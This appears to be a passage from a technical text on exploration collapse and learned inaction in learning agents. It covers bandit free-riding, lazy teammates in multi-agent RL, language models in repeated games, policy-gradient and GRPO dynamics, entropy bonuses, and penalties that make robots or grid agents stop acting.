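If players can see each other's results, each would rather leave the experiments to others. Bolton and Harris (1999), in *Strategic Experimentation*, analysed this free-riding in a bandit problem with many players.

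Keller, Rady and Cripps (2004), in *Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits*, worked out a simpler version that fits oil companies deciding whether to drill at a new site. Each company divides its effort between an old field with a steady income $s$ and the new site. If the site is good, finds come at random times, at an average rate $\lambda$, and bring in a higher average income $g$. If it is bad, nobody ever finds anything. A single find tells every company that the site is good, and until then they all grow steadily more pessimistic. With a discount rate $r$, and $\mu=r/\lambda$, a group of $N$ companies that share their profits should stop drilling when the probability that the site is good falls to

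$$p^*_N=\frac{\mu s}{(\mu+N)(g-s)+\mu s}.$$

With $s=1$, $g=2$ and $\mu=0.5$, a company that cares only about today's income stops at 50 percent. A forward-looking company on its own stops at 25 percent, because a find would pay off for a long time. Five companies working together should continue down to about 8 percent, because all five benefit from a find.

Five self-interested companies explore much less than five partners. Keller and colleagues study equilibria in which each company's choice depends only on the current belief that the site is good. They prove that in the only symmetric one, every company stops exploring when that belief falls to 25 percent, the same point at which a single company would stop. If the companies start from even odds, Bayes' rule gives the probability of missing a good site as $p^*/(1-p^*)$, where $p^*$ is the belief at which they stop. That is 33 percent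 for five rivals and 9 percent for five partners.

Bolton and Harris show that a player may instead experiment more, to bring forward other players' experiments and learn from their results. This does not happen in the oil model, because one find settles the question and leaves the pioneer nothing to learn from the others. Taking turns does help in this model. A company that knows it will be the last to drill has no reason to do more than it would alone. But if the companies alternate forever in smaller and smaller instalments, no company is last, and together they can gather nearly the right amount of information, although too slowly.

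Free-riding also depends on which strategies the model allows. In *Overcoming Free-Riding in Bandit Games* (2019), Hörner and colleagues drop the requirement that choices depend only on the current belief, and find efficient equilibria whenever payoffs include a continuous random fluctuation. The oil model has no such fluctuation, so this result does not apply to the five companies.

Unlike the bettor, a free-rider keeps learning from others while idle. If any company strikes oil, the others resume drilling, so the group gets stuck only when every company has stopped. Free-riders also differ from the shoppers of Banihashem and colleagues, who buy only once and never wait for someone else to experiment.

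### Learners that follow their rewards

Ana and Ben respond only to their own earnings and have no theory about each other. Researchers have studied many such learners. In a model that Laslier and colleagues analysed in 2001, the learner adds each payoff to a score for the action that earned it and chooses actions with probabilities proportional to their scores. Erev and Roth studied a variant in 1998 that also gives every action a small bonus each round.

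In their review, Fudenberg and Levine explain why Laslier's learner never drops an action entirely. All payoffs in the model are positive, and scores grow at most in proportion to time, so an action's probability falls no faster than $1/t$. A bettor who learns this way against fixed odds ends up with the best action. By a theorem of Hopkins and Posch, two traders who learn this way would also settle on an equilibrium, but it could be the one in which they stay at home.

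In other models, the learner has an aspiration level. It repeats an action whose reward met that level and tends to switch after one whose reward fell short. If Ana and Ben both aspire to a reward of 1, a day at home disappoints them both, so both switch and meet at the market. They would rarely go on the same day if each made random trips independently.

But in several of these models, an agent's aspiration is the average of its past payoffs. Ana and Ben have each made one wasted trip and no successful one, so both averages are below zero and a day at home meets their aspirations.

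Aspiration models were mostly built for the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if they both cooperate than if they both defect. Fudenberg and Levine report proofs that aspiration learners can reach lasting cooperation in this game. Macy and Flache (2002) describe one way this happens, in which both players happen to cooperate several times in a row, are satisfied with the result, and keep cooperating.

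A player who is stuck on defection may be showing exploration collapse, but not withdrawal or learned inaction. Defecting affects the other player, can earn a high payoff, and shows the defector what the other player does.

Hauert, De Monte and colleagues (2002) studied a game that players can choose to sit out. Each participant may pay 1 into a pot, which is tripled and divided equally among all participants, including those who paid nothing. Suppose groups have up to five members, and a player who sits out receives 1.

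If all five contribute, each earns 2. A member who holds back while the other four contribute gets 12/5 = 2.4, so defection spreads. When everyone defects, they all earn 0 and would do better to leave. Once most people have left, the remaining groups are small. In a group of two, a contributor gets back 1.5 for each 1 contributed, so contributing is profitable whatever the other member does, and two contributors earn 2 each. This draws people back in, the groups grow, and defection again becomes more profitable than contributing, which makes sitting out one stage in a cycle.

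The traders never get this recovery, because a trader who returns alone loses by it. In Hauert and colleagues' game, a volunteer who finds no partner receives the same payoff of 1 as someone who sat out, and so loses nothing by trying to return. Whether withdrawal lasts depends heavily on how much an agent loses by returning alone.

### Teammates that stop contributing

Engineers often train several agents on one shared reward. Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017), in *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, found that sometimes only one agent stays active while the other becomes a "lazy agent". This happens when one agent has learned something useful and the other's clumsy attempts get in its way. They give the example of a soccer team rewarded for goals. If the better player scores with half her shots and the weaker one with a fifth, the team scores 0.3 fewer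 goals on average each time the weaker player shoots instead of the better one. The weaker player therefore learns not to shoot and gets no practice.

Sunehag and colleagues estimated a team's future reward as a sum of separate estimates, one for each agent, based on what that agent had seen. Over seven tasks, this worked much better than training the agents independently or treating them as one big agent. In one task, two agents fetch objects in a maze. The team earns 3 points for a pick-up and 5 for a delivery, and each agent can also stand still. Even with this method, one agent became lazy in the maze with a single narrow corridor unless the two shared the same network weights. Sharing makes it hard for one agent to specialise in idling, because the same network controls both. With shared weights and a label for each agent's role, the pair learned the task perfectly.

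The lazy agent plays so badly that staying out of the way may be its best option for now. But it is stuck in a local optimum, because the best plan in the fetching task has the two agents take turns, and neither can learn its part while one of them stands still.

*Potential-based Credit Assignment for Cooperative RL-based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) describes a different cause of laziness. When agents share a reward, each is also rewarded for its teammates' good work. The paper's remedy is to reward each agent for its own contribution. This stops agents from being rewarded for others' work, but it might not help the weak soccer player, because her contribution is negative until she improves.

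Shared rewards would help Ana and Ben a little. If Ana counted their joint earnings, going would be worth $4p-(1-p)=5p-1$ and staying at home would be worth $-p$, because Ben might waste a trip. She should then go if he comes more than one time in six, instead of one in three. If he comes less often than that, she still learns to stay at home. *Adaptive Value Decomposition with Greedy Marginal Contribution Computation* (2023) shows more generally that if one lazy partner can ruin the task, the value an agent learns for cooperating is an average weighted by how often its partners are lazy.

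Some later methods rule out this kind of game by assumption. *Learning to Coordinate via Multiple Graph Neural Networks* (2021) describes one, QMIX, which replaces the sum with a more flexible formula but requires that the team's value never fall when one agent's own value rises. The traders' game breaks that condition because going to market is better than staying home only if the other trader goes too.

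### Language models in repeated games

In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 and four other language models play ten-round games, with the results of earlier rounds included in each prompt. In their Prisoner's Dilemma, each player got 8 points if both cooperated and 5 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 10 and the other player got 0. One opponent was a program that defected in the first round and cooperated in every later one. Against this program, GPT-4 cooperated in the first round and defected in the remaining nine.

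GPT-4's refusal to cooperate again was profitable, although it looks like a grudge. GPT-4 earned 90 points by continuing to defect, and it would have earned 72 if it had gone back to cooperating. It cooperated in all ten rounds with a program that always cooperated. When the experimenters told GPT-4 that the other player sometimes made mistakes, it began to cooperate again after a defection. So its refusal was neither fixed nor a form of inaction.

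It was not typical of all models either. In *Can LLMs effectively provide game-theoretic-based scenarios for cybersecurity?* (2025), mutual cooperation rose over the rounds for Claude 3.5, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large. *FAIRGAME* (2025) found more defection on average when the payoffs were harsher and more cooperation when they were milder.

None of these Prisoner's Dilemma experiments lets a model leave the game. Models must also cooperate or defect in each round of *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) and *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2025). *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (2025) comes closer to offering an exit. Its models act as users, developers and regulators of AI, and the users can withhold their trust. Playing ten rounds instead of one changed GPT-4o's choices more than Mistral Large's, but this does not show whether users who had been let down kept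 withholding trust after the developers became trustworthy.

Akata and colleagues' game could test for withdrawal if the model were allowed to sit out any round for 6 points, which is more than it gets from mutual defection and less than it gets from mutual cooperation. Sitting out would be its best move against a partner who cooperates less than one time in five. The experimenters could start with such a partner, make it cooperative after a few rounds, and hide the partner's moves whenever the model sits out. A model that began sitting out early and never played again to check whether the partner had changed, with many rounds left, would be doing what Ana did.

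## How policy-gradient training stops sampling an action

The bettor and the two traders choose by comparing estimates, so one bad result can make them stop choosing an option they had chosen every round. Policy-gradient training, a common way to apply trial-and-error learning to language models, adjusts the action probabilities directly. It raises the probability of sampled actions that did better than average and lowers the probability of those that did worse. No probability reaches exactly zero, so the agent can still sample any action, but it may go without sampling one for longer than anyone is willing to keep training.

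### The two-action case

Suppose an agent either acts or idles. It acts with probability

$$p=\sigma(v)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-v}},$$

where $v$ is a number that training adjusts. At $v=0$ the agent acts half the time, and at $v=-4.6$ it acts 1 percent of the time. Idling pays 0 and acting pays $m$ on average, so the expected reward is $pm$. Its slope with respect to $v$ is

$$\frac{d(pm)}{dv}=p(1-p)\,m.$$

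Each update moves $v$ by this slope times a step size. The factor $p(1-p)$ is 0.25 at $p=0.5$ and 0.0099 at $p=0.01$. The update towards acting is therefore only about 4 percent as large for an agent that acts 1 percent of the time as for one that acts half the time, however worthwhile acting has become.

The cause is a lack of samples. When the agent acts and receives a reward $r$, $v$ changes by the step size times $(1-p)r$. When it idles, the reward is zero and $v$ does not change. A single attempt at $p=0.01$ changes $v$ almost twice as much as one at $p=0.5$, but attempts are fifty times rarer.

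Adding up the updates gives the time to recover. With a step size of 0.1 and $m=1$, the agent needs this long to get back to acting half the time:

| Probability of acting | Push, compared with $p=0.5$ | Updates to return to 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 36% | 133 |
| 1% | 4% | 1,082 |
| 0.1% | 0.4% | 10,128 |

The probability of acting takes as long to recover as it took to fall if each attempt earns as much later as it lost at first. If an unskilled agent instead loses 4 points per attempt and gains only half a point once skilled, the probability would fall from 50 percent to 1 percent in about 270 updates and take about 2,160 to return to 50 percent.

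If acting were always better on average than not acting, exact updates would only raise $v$ in this model. Something else, such as early losses or unlucky samples, must therefore lower the probability of acting first. In a network, losses on other tasks can also lower it, because the same weights control behaviour on all tasks. Che and colleagues prove that if each question had its own $v$ instead of sharing weights, and the pull towards the original model were weak enough, their abstaining model would learn to answer the questions worth answering.

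### Groups without an attempt

Many language-model developers use GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which samples several attempts at the same task and scores each one against the rest of its group:

$$\text{advantage}=\frac{\text{reward}-\text{group mean}}{\text{group standard deviation}}.$$

At $p=0.01$, all eight attempts in a group are idle with probability $0.99^8$, or about 92 percent. All eight rewards are then zero, so no attempt is better than the group average and the group contributes no reward signal. This is the same shortage of samples as in the table, so multiplying the two effects would count it twice. A batch of 128 such groups would still contain about ten with at least one attempt that isn't idle.

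A group can also be uninformative when the agent does act. If each attempt succeeds 5 percent of the time and all failures score the same, 66 percent of groups of eight attempts contain only failures. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, recommends training on tasks that the model solves 20 to 80 percent of the time. At a 20 percent success rate, the share of groups with only failures falls to 17 percent.

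At $p=0.01$, a group that contains an attempt nearly always contains just one. Che and colleagues show that the advantage of a lone attempt in a group of size $G$ is $\sqrt{G-1}$ if its reward is positive and $-\sqrt{G-1}$ if negative, whatever the size of the reward. For $G=8$, the advantage is plus or minus 2.65.

This can teach the agent to avoid an action whose average reward is positive. Suppose acting wins 10 points one time in five and loses 1 point otherwise, for an average gain of 1.2. Plain policy gradient would make acting more likely. With GRPO, when only one attempt in each group acts, that attempt receives an advantage of −2.65 four times in five and +2.65 one time in five, so acting becomes even less likely.

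Some training systems discard groups whose rewards are all equal and sample new ones. At $p=0.01$, this takes about 13 groups, or just over 100 attempts, for each group kept. Resampling cannot help with the good bet above, because the surviving groups still don't reflect the size of the win. Che and colleagues calculate that when lone attempts fail more often than they succeed, resampling makes the collapse faster per training step and leaves it unchanged per attempt sampled.

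### Long delays without bad luck

An agent can stay on the wrong action for thousands of updates even if every update is exact. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (Mei, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) demonstrates this with three actions that earn rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1. The exact update depends only on the differences between rewards, so subtracting 0.9 from each reward leaves the update unchanged. The three actions then correspond to a skilled action that earns 0.1, an idle action that earns 0, and a blunder that loses 0.8.

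In one comparison, two starting policies both blunder 94 percent of the time. The first takes the skilled action 5 percent of the time and idles 1 percent, and it is close to optimal after 100 updates. The second takes the skilled action 1 percent of the time and idles 5 percent. It gets stuck idling and needs more than 7,000 updates to escape.

The reason lies in the general form of the update, which moves each action's number in proportion to

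$$\pi(a)\,\bigl(r(a)-\text{average reward}\bigr),$$

where $\pi(a)$ is the action's current probability. At the second starting point the average reward is −0.75, so both idling and the skilled action look good. Their pushes are 0.038 and 0.0085. Idling gets more than four times the push, although it is the worse of the two, because it is five times as likely. Once the blunders have gone, the agent idles nearly all the time and its average reward is close to 0. The skilled action is then only 0.1 better than average, down from 0.85, and the agent seldom takes it.

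The agent is right to prefer doing nothing to acting badly, but it learns this preference so strongly that learning the next thing takes seventy times as long.

*Escaping the Gravitational Pull of Softmax* (Mei, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) calls this dependence on the starting point a "gravity well" and attributes it to the softmax. The softmax is the standard formula for turning a list of numbers into probabilities, and $\sigma(v)$ is its two-action case. *Beyond the Policy Gradient Theorem for Efficient Policy Updates in Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2022) shows that the well cannot form if the action with the highest estimated value always gets the largest update, and gives two update rules with this property.

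Plain policy gradient does reach the best policy eventually. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) proves this for exact updates, even though nearly deterministic policies have gradients close to zero. Mei, Xiao and colleagues then established the speed. For a single repeated choice, the shortfall after $t$ updates is at most of the order of

$$\frac{1}{c^2t},$$

where $c$ is the lowest probability that the best action has at any point in training. If $c=0.01$, this is $10{,}000/t$, which promises little in the first ten thousand updates.

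The convergence proofs require exact gradients and a separate adjustable number for every action in every situation. They also require that training sometimes start in each situation, since an agent can't improve its choices in situations it never visits. Training a neural network on samples doesn't meet the first two conditions. Even when all three hold, *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods in Reinforcement Learning, Games and Control* (2023) reports that some many-step tasks take exponentially long, or longer, to get within a fixed distance of the best policy.

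### Commitment after unlucky samples

Natural policy gradient avoids the slow plateau by dividing each sampled update by the probability of the sampled action, so a rare attempt moves $v$ much further. With exact gradients it is far faster than plain policy gradient, but with samples it can settle permanently on the wrong action.

In *Beyond variance reduction*, Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020) showed that a policy-gradient learner can settle on the worse of two actions, even when the actions always give rewards of 1 and 0. Policy-gradient methods usually subtract a number called a baseline from each reward to reduce noise. Here the baseline was −1, so the worse action scored 0 − (−1) = +1, and its probability went up each time the agent picked it. They ran the learner 100 times at each of three step sizes, for 200 steps a run. It settled on the worse action in 5, 14 and 22 percent of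 runs, from the smallest step size to the largest.

Whether such an agent ever tries the other action depends on how quickly the probability of trying it shrinks. Mei, Dai and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization*, measure this with a "committal rate", which is how fast an action's probability approaches 1 if the agent draws that action every time.

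As with the bettor and the two traders, the result depends on whether the chances of trying a different action add up to a finite sum. If the chance at step $t$ falls like $1/t$, the sum is infinite and the agent is certain to try one eventually. If the chances are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the sum is finite and the agent has a 50% chance of never trying one.

Mei, Dai and colleagues prove that this trade-off is general. If a method has no outside information about which action is best but is certain to reach it, its shortfall shrinks no faster than $1/t$. Any faster method has some chance of failing permanently. With plain softmax policy gradient, the chance of being far from the best policy goes to zero, but natural policy gradient can end up on any action, including the worst. These results assume rewards without noise, so they leave out the unlucky rewards that ruined the bettor, and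 chance affects only which actions the agent draws.

Another proposal is to train several copies of the agent and keep the best. If each run has an independent 22 percent chance of failing, the chance that five runs all fail is about 1 in 2,000.

Choosing a better baseline is a simpler remedy. Chung and colleagues prove that in one three-action problem, the baseline that minimises noise can leave the agent permanently stuck on a worse action, while a noisier one guarantees that it learns the best action. The safe baseline lies between the best and second-best rewards, so only the best action earns more than the baseline. If acting earns 0.1 and idling earns 0, a baseline of 0.05 would make idling slightly less likely after every idle round, much like the aspiration level that sends Ana and Ben back to market. However, the designer has to know the rewards to choose this baseline.

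The usual baseline is the agent's own estimated average reward. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) proves that natural policy gradient with this baseline converges to the best policy, again for rewards without noise. An agent that has been losing points has a negative average, so idling scores as better than average, which is correct while the losses continue. But if the estimate lags, training could keep reinforcing idling after the agent has mostly stopped losing points.

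Forced exploration gives a guarantee that also covers noisy rewards, which Chung and colleagues prove for bandits with one best action, bounded rewards and any bounded baseline. The agent must sample every action with probability at least $\varepsilon_t$ at step $t$, where $t\,\varepsilon_t^2$ grows without limit, and correct its updates for the extra sampling. A constant rate of 5 percent meets this condition, but a rate of $1/t$ doesn't, even though it would make the bettor bet infinitely often.

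Their theorems don't extend easily to tasks with many steps, so they simulated one such task. An agent started in one room of a four-room grid, with rewards of 0.3 and 0.6 in the adjacent rooms and a reward of 1 in the furthest room. With the lowest baseline, the agent's choices became nearly deterministic early, and it reached no reward within the time limit. This is exploration collapse, but we can't tell from a return of zero whether the agent stood still or walked into walls.

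### Entropy collapse in language models

Entropy measures how spread out a policy's probabilities are. It falls as training makes the actions that have earned reward more likely. Reinforcement learning can lower entropy so far that a language model's attempts at a task become nearly identical. GRPO learns from differences in reward within a group of attempts, so it stops providing a training signal when those attempts all earn the same reward.

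Verma describes such a run with Qwen3-4B, a small model trained to answer questions by searching for information over several turns. Its average entropy per token fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps, and it stopped improving. If the model were choosing between only two tokens, this would mean the probability of the less likely one fell from about 5 percent to about 1 percent. In practice, it chooses among many tokens and is nearly certain about most of its choices, so the average doesn't show what happened at the few points where its answers could have diverged.

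Verma says the model fell back on habitual phrasings, default search queries and first-guess answers. This was not learned inaction, because the model still searched and answered. It would have been learned inaction if the model had habitually stopped before searching when searching would have helped.

This is one practitioner's account of one project. Verma logged the start and end values and filled in the curve between them, so the run gives little evidence of when entropy fell or whether it fell before the stall. Other runs in the book also weaken the case for a link between entropy and learning. In one, entropy stayed high while accuracy went up and down repeatedly, and some later runs made useful improvements with low entropy.

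### What an entropy bonus can do

A common remedy is to add a bonus for entropy to the reward. In the two-action case, a bonus of strength $\tau$ (tau) changes the push on $v$ to

$$p(1-p)\,(m-\tau v).$$

When $v$ is very negative, the term $-\tau v$ pushes it back up, but the factor $p(1-p)$ multiplies everything and shrinks faster than $|v|$ grows. Che and colleagues prove that the pull of an entropy bonus and the pull of the usual penalty for drifting from the original model both vanish as the probability of acting approaches zero.

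Training with the bonus settles at $v=m/\tau$. If acting loses 1 point on average during early training, keeping the agent acting at least 1 percent of the time takes a $\tau$ of about 0.22. If acting later earns 0.1, the agent will act only 61 percent of the time under the same bonus. With a weaker bonus of $\tau=0.01$, the agent would almost always act once acting earned 0.1, but during the losing period its probability of acting could fall towards $e^{-100}$.

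Verma ran into the same difficulty in practice with two versions of the search agent, each using a constant entropy bonus. Entropy still collapsed with the small bonus, and the model produced incoherent text with the large one. Two versions of one agent can't establish Verma's conclusion that no constant bonus works, but the calculation above shows why a bonus that suits one stage of training may fail at another.

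Mei and colleagues prove that, with exact gradients, the bonus makes the shortfall shrink exponentially instead of like $1/t$, though the policy converges to one that is slightly too random by design. They suggest using the bonus at first and then switching it off or fading it out, but they could prove only partial results for fading. They also point out that the bonus encourages randomness everywhere, regardless of which actions the agent knows least about.

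A log barrier, which penalises small probabilities through their logarithm, works better when an action's probability is near zero. *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods in Reinforcement Learning, Games and Control* reports a proof that it avoids the exponential delays. In the two-action case, a barrier of strength $\omega$ adds a push of $\omega(1-2p)/2$, which stays close to its maximum of $\omega/2$ as $p$ approaches zero. With $\omega=0.02$, the agent keeps acting 1 percent of the time while acting loses 1 point, and it acts 91 percent of the time once acting earns 0.1. The barrier suits a choice between acting and idling much better than it suits a language model's whole vocabulary, where most tokens should have almost no chance of coming next.

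Verma's preferred fix, Clip-Cov, limits updates on the few tokens where training most strongly reinforces a choice the model already favours. With Clip-Cov and a looser cap on how fast rare tokens can gain probability, entropy settled at around 0.73, then fell slowly to about 0.64 by step 750. That is more than three times the collapsed run's starting entropy, so the two runs are hard to compare. The looser cap alone had only delayed the collapse.

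### When the network stops learning

All of these agents would learn from acting if they acted more often, unlike an agent whose network has lost plasticity. One sign of lost plasticity is a growing number of dormant neurons, which contribute almost nothing to the network's output. Sokar and colleagues reported this growth in 2023 in networks that estimate action values.

In *No Representation, No Trust* (2024), Moalla, Miele and colleagues found similar damage in PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), a widely used policy-gradient method. PPO makes several passes over each batch of experience and limits how far those passes together can move the policy from the one that collected the batch. Performance collapsed in three of the six Atari games and on three of the four simulated robot bodies tested. More passes over each batch brought the collapse on sooner.

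To test plasticity directly, researchers gave copies of the network from different stages of training the same new task, imitating a randomly initialised network. Copies from later in training did worse, and the error rose sharply around the time performance collapsed.

In the game Phoenix, nearly all the neurons in the network's last hidden layer went dead, so the network could no longer distinguish one situation from another. It gave the same, almost uniform action probabilities everywhere, so its entropy was high and would not have revealed the failure. Idle policies can also have high entropy, so checking entropy can miss them too.

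PPO's limit on policy changes did not prevent the collapse. It restricts how much an update can change the policy in the situation it was computed for, but in a damaged network the same update also shifts the policy in other situations. Moalla and colleagues added a penalty for large changes in the network's internal features. This kept more neurons active, and performance no longer collapsed in Phoenix or in a second game, NameThisGame.

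## Penalties, constraints and risk aversion that favour standing still

Policy-gradient training is slow to revive an action that the agent has nearly stopped taking. The reward often causes the agent to stop taking it in the first place. Designers penalise falls, collisions or wasted energy, and an unskilled agent incurs these penalties long before it receives any positive reward.

Suppose reaching the goal gives a reward of 10 and every attempt incurs a penalty of 0.5. An untrained agent that succeeds 2 percent of the time would average 0.02 × 10 − 0.5 = −0.3 per attempt, compared with 0 for idling. A trained agent that succeeds 90 percent of the time would average 8.5 per attempt.

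Idling is a local optimum here. An agent that never attempts the task loses reward if it starts attempting it occasionally. Getting slightly better at the task doesn't change its reward either, because it never uses the skill. Attempts break even only at a success rate of 5 percent, so the agent has to keep making attempts that lose reward on average until it reaches that rate.

### A race between skill and willingness

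Let $p$ be the probability that the agent makes an attempt, $q$ its success rate and $c$ the cost of an attempt. The expected reward is $p(10q-c)$. If training adjusts one number for willingness and another for skill, as in the two-action case of the previous section, the exact updates are proportional to

$$p(1-p)(10q-c)\quad\text{for willingness,}\qquad 10\,p\,q(1-q)\quad\text{for skill.}$$

The willingness update is negative until attempts break even. The skill update shrinks as the agent makes fewer attempts. With a step size of 0.1, an agent that starts out attempting half the time and succeeding 2 percent of the time fares as follows:

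| Cost of an attempt | Success rate needed to break even | Lowest probability of attempting | Updates until attempts break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5% | 42% | about 70 |
| 1 | 10% | 15% | about 175 |
| 2 | 20% | 0.2% | about 6,000 |

With a penalty of 0.5, the agent makes slightly fewer attempts at first and then recovers. With a penalty of 2, it almost stops trying, although a trained agent would still earn 7 per attempt. A reward function can therefore rank trained policies correctly and still make the good one very hard to learn.

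Exact updates also make learning look easier than it is, because real training uses samples. An agent with a 2 percent success rate has a 36 percent chance of seeing no success in its first 50 attempts.

### Robots that stand still

Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots*, trained a controller for ANYmal, a four-legged robot. The robot moved unnaturally when penalties on joint torque and speed were low, but high penalties made it stand still, because standing was already a good local optimum.

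To solve this, they phased in the penalties. They multiplied every cost, except those that measured the task itself, such as the error in the robot's speed, by a factor that started at 0.3 and approached 1. After each training iteration they raised the factor to the power 0.997, which brings it to 0.41 after 100 iterations, 0.76 after 500 and 0.94 after 1,000. They recommend choosing the starting value by watching whether the robot stands still during the first hundred iterations.

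The same schedule would rescue the agent in the table that faces a cost of 2. Its cost would start at 0.6 and stay below 1 for about 180 updates. At a constant cost of 1, the agent breaks even in 175 updates, so it would break even sooner on the schedule, while still making at least 15 percent of its possible attempts.

The finished controller ran at 1.5 metres per second on the real robot, 25 percent faster than ANYmal's previous record. But Hwangbo and colleagues mention the standing behaviour only as design experience and give no measured comparison of training with and without the schedule, so their account is good evidence that the problem occurs but weaker evidence of how much the schedule contributed.

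A schedule can also depend on the robot's progress instead of training time. In *GeCCo* (2025), which trains legged robots to make contact at chosen points, the penalties start at zero and grow with the difficulty level. The level rises when the robot completes at least ten stages in an episode and drops when it completes fewer than five. A robot that stops moving therefore gets lower penalties, whereas a time-based schedule would keep raising them.

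*Learning to Recover* (2025) trains a robot with wheels on its legs to get up after a fall, which can take large, counterintuitive rolling movements. Within each episode, the reward is lenient about odd postures at first and becomes strict later. This schedule slowed learning, so the designers added a second one across training to compensate.

Another approach is to penalise idleness. *Robust Fall Recovery for Armless Bipedal-Wheeled Robots Via Force-Guided Learning* (2026) ends the episode and applies a penalty when a robot touches the ground for more than 10 seconds, explicitly to stop robots from lying idle. In the worked example with a cost of 0.5, a penalty of 0.4 for idling would make even an untrained attempt better than idling.

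But this penalty for idleness lowers the break-even success rate from 5 percent to 1 percent, so an agent that can never do better than 3 percent would keep trying and lose an average of 0.2 per attempt. Penalizing idleness makes most sense when the designer knows that the robot can learn the task, as with getting up off the floor.

Heavy penalties can also restrict a robot's movement without stopping it. *Motion Priors Reimagined* (2025) compared six penalties, with weights from 0 to −100, on departures from a walking style the robot had already learned. All six policies did well on nearly flat ground. Those with weights heavier than −10 did worse on high steps and steep slopes, so a test on easy terrain would have missed the problem.

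Trading costs create the same incentive. If a trade costs 0.1 percent and the price then moves 0.5 percent up or down, a trader needs to predict the direction correctly 60 percent of the time to break even. A trader that is right 55 percent of the time should stay out of the market, but one that could reach 65 percent with practice might give up too early.

But a trader can practise without trading, because it sees the price move either way, like the investor in Slivkins's example. Training only on the profits from completed trades discards this information. If training also scores the forecasts behind trades the trader didn't make, the trader can keep improving while it isn't trading.

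### Random movement among safe cells

A cleaner test is to train the same agents with and without a penalty. Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen (2026), in *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory*, did this in MysteryPath, a grid with a visible goal and an invisible path to it. Stepping off the path sends the agent back to the start. Each episode has a new path and lasts at most 128 steps, so the agent has to find the path by trial and error and remember what it has found. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 1.

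The MysteryPath experiments covered five kinds of network with memory and one without, each trained for 20 million steps in each of ten runs. With no penalty, the networks with memory reached the goal in 14 to 20 percent of test episodes. With a penalty of 1/128 for each step off the path, the success rate of all six kinds fell to 0.00. The agents stopped falling and let every episode run out of time. MysteryPath has no action for standing still, but agents can idle by moving back and forth among cells known to be safe, which incurs no penalty and makes no progress.

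This was learned inaction, because acting would have earned more reward than staying safe. With a bonus for exploring, one kind of network, GatedDeltaNet, reached the goal in 63 percent of episodes and fell about seven times per episode. Its average reward per episode, excluding the bonus and before discounting, was 0.63 − 7/128, or about 0.58, compared with 0 for staying safe. Even GRU, an older and weaker kind, would have earned about 0.11 with 14 falls and a success rate of 22 percent. The network without memory may have been right to stay put, since it could not remember the path it found.

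Malegaonkar and colleagues say that the penalty leaves the best policy unchanged because falls are avoidable, but this is true only for an agent that already knows the path. An agent facing a new invisible path has to risk some falls, so the penalty reduces what the best possible agent can earn, though not by enough to make idling worthwhile.

The entropy of the idle agents' choices stayed high. On a stretch of path with two safe directions, an agent that picks between them at random has half the maximum entropy for a choice of four moves, while a skilled agent has almost none. An engineer who monitored only entropy would worry about the skilled agent and overlook the idle one. The problem was revealed by the number of falls per episode, which dropped to zero while the success rate was also zero.

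Two exploration bonuses got the agents moving again. E3B rewards observations unlike those seen earlier in the episode, and NovelD rewards first visits to places less familiar than the one the agent just left. With either bonus, GatedDeltaNet and a similar network called RetNet reached the goal in 55 to 59 percent of episodes despite the penalty, about as often as they did with the bonus and no penalty. But an agent must also remember what it finds, and GRU and LSTM, another older network, reached the goal in only 13 to 17 percent of episodes, close to the 14 percent they managed with neither bonus nor penalty.

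Averaged over all steps, E3B's bonus was 2.6 times the penalty and NovelD's was only 0.3 times. NovelD concentrates its bonus on a small share of steps, so these averages don't establish Malegaonkar and colleagues' conclusion that a bonus can work without exceeding the penalty. If NovelD gave a bonus on one step in ten, each bonus would be three times the penalty. A larger bonus also isn't always better. When Malegaonkar and colleagues more than tripled the weight of E3B in two short runs without a penalty, success fell to zero.

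They also attribute the collapse to agents never finding the goal. They report that agents without a bonus never reached it, while agents with a bonus first reached it within 10,000 steps. But the first weight update comes after 8,192 steps, and eleven of the twelve first successes they list came before it, when the bonus could not yet have changed the agents' behaviour. Untrained agents without a bonus should have been about as likely to succeed that early. The collapse is not in doubt, but the agents that collapsed may have reached the goal a few times at the start and then stopped trying.

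A tiny reward for idling did almost as much harm as the penalty for acting. In this version, agents received less than a thousandth of a point each time they revisited a cell. Collecting this reward for ever would be worth at most 0.16, compared with 1 for reaching the goal. Success rates for the networks with memory still fell to between 2 and 7 percent, and the bonuses again helped the stronger networks recover.

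The penalty caused no such collapse in a second task, MemoryS13. In this task, the agent sees an object near the start, walks down a corridor and must choose the matching object at a junction. The paper attributes the difference to the lack of a penalty-free safe state in this task, but its appendix describes a "done" action that carries no penalty and calls it a "zero-cost sanctuary".

The worked example offers a better explanation. An agent that reaches the junction and guesses is right half the time, for an expected reward of 0.5. The penalty is 1/845 per move, so even a 40-move trip loses less than 0.05. Acting is therefore worthwhile long before the agent has learned to remember anything, whereas on the hidden path an agent that can't remember mostly falls.

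### A trap that agents fail to leave

*The Agency Circuit* (Shahid, 2026) describes agents that fall into "paralyzing inaction" after repeated bad outcomes, and proposes a remedy. The test environment is a 20 by 20 grid with a 5 by 5 penalised zone in the middle. Reaching the goal earns a reward of 10, while an ordinary step carries a penalty of 0.01 and any action inside the zone a penalty of 0.1. An episode ends after 500 steps.

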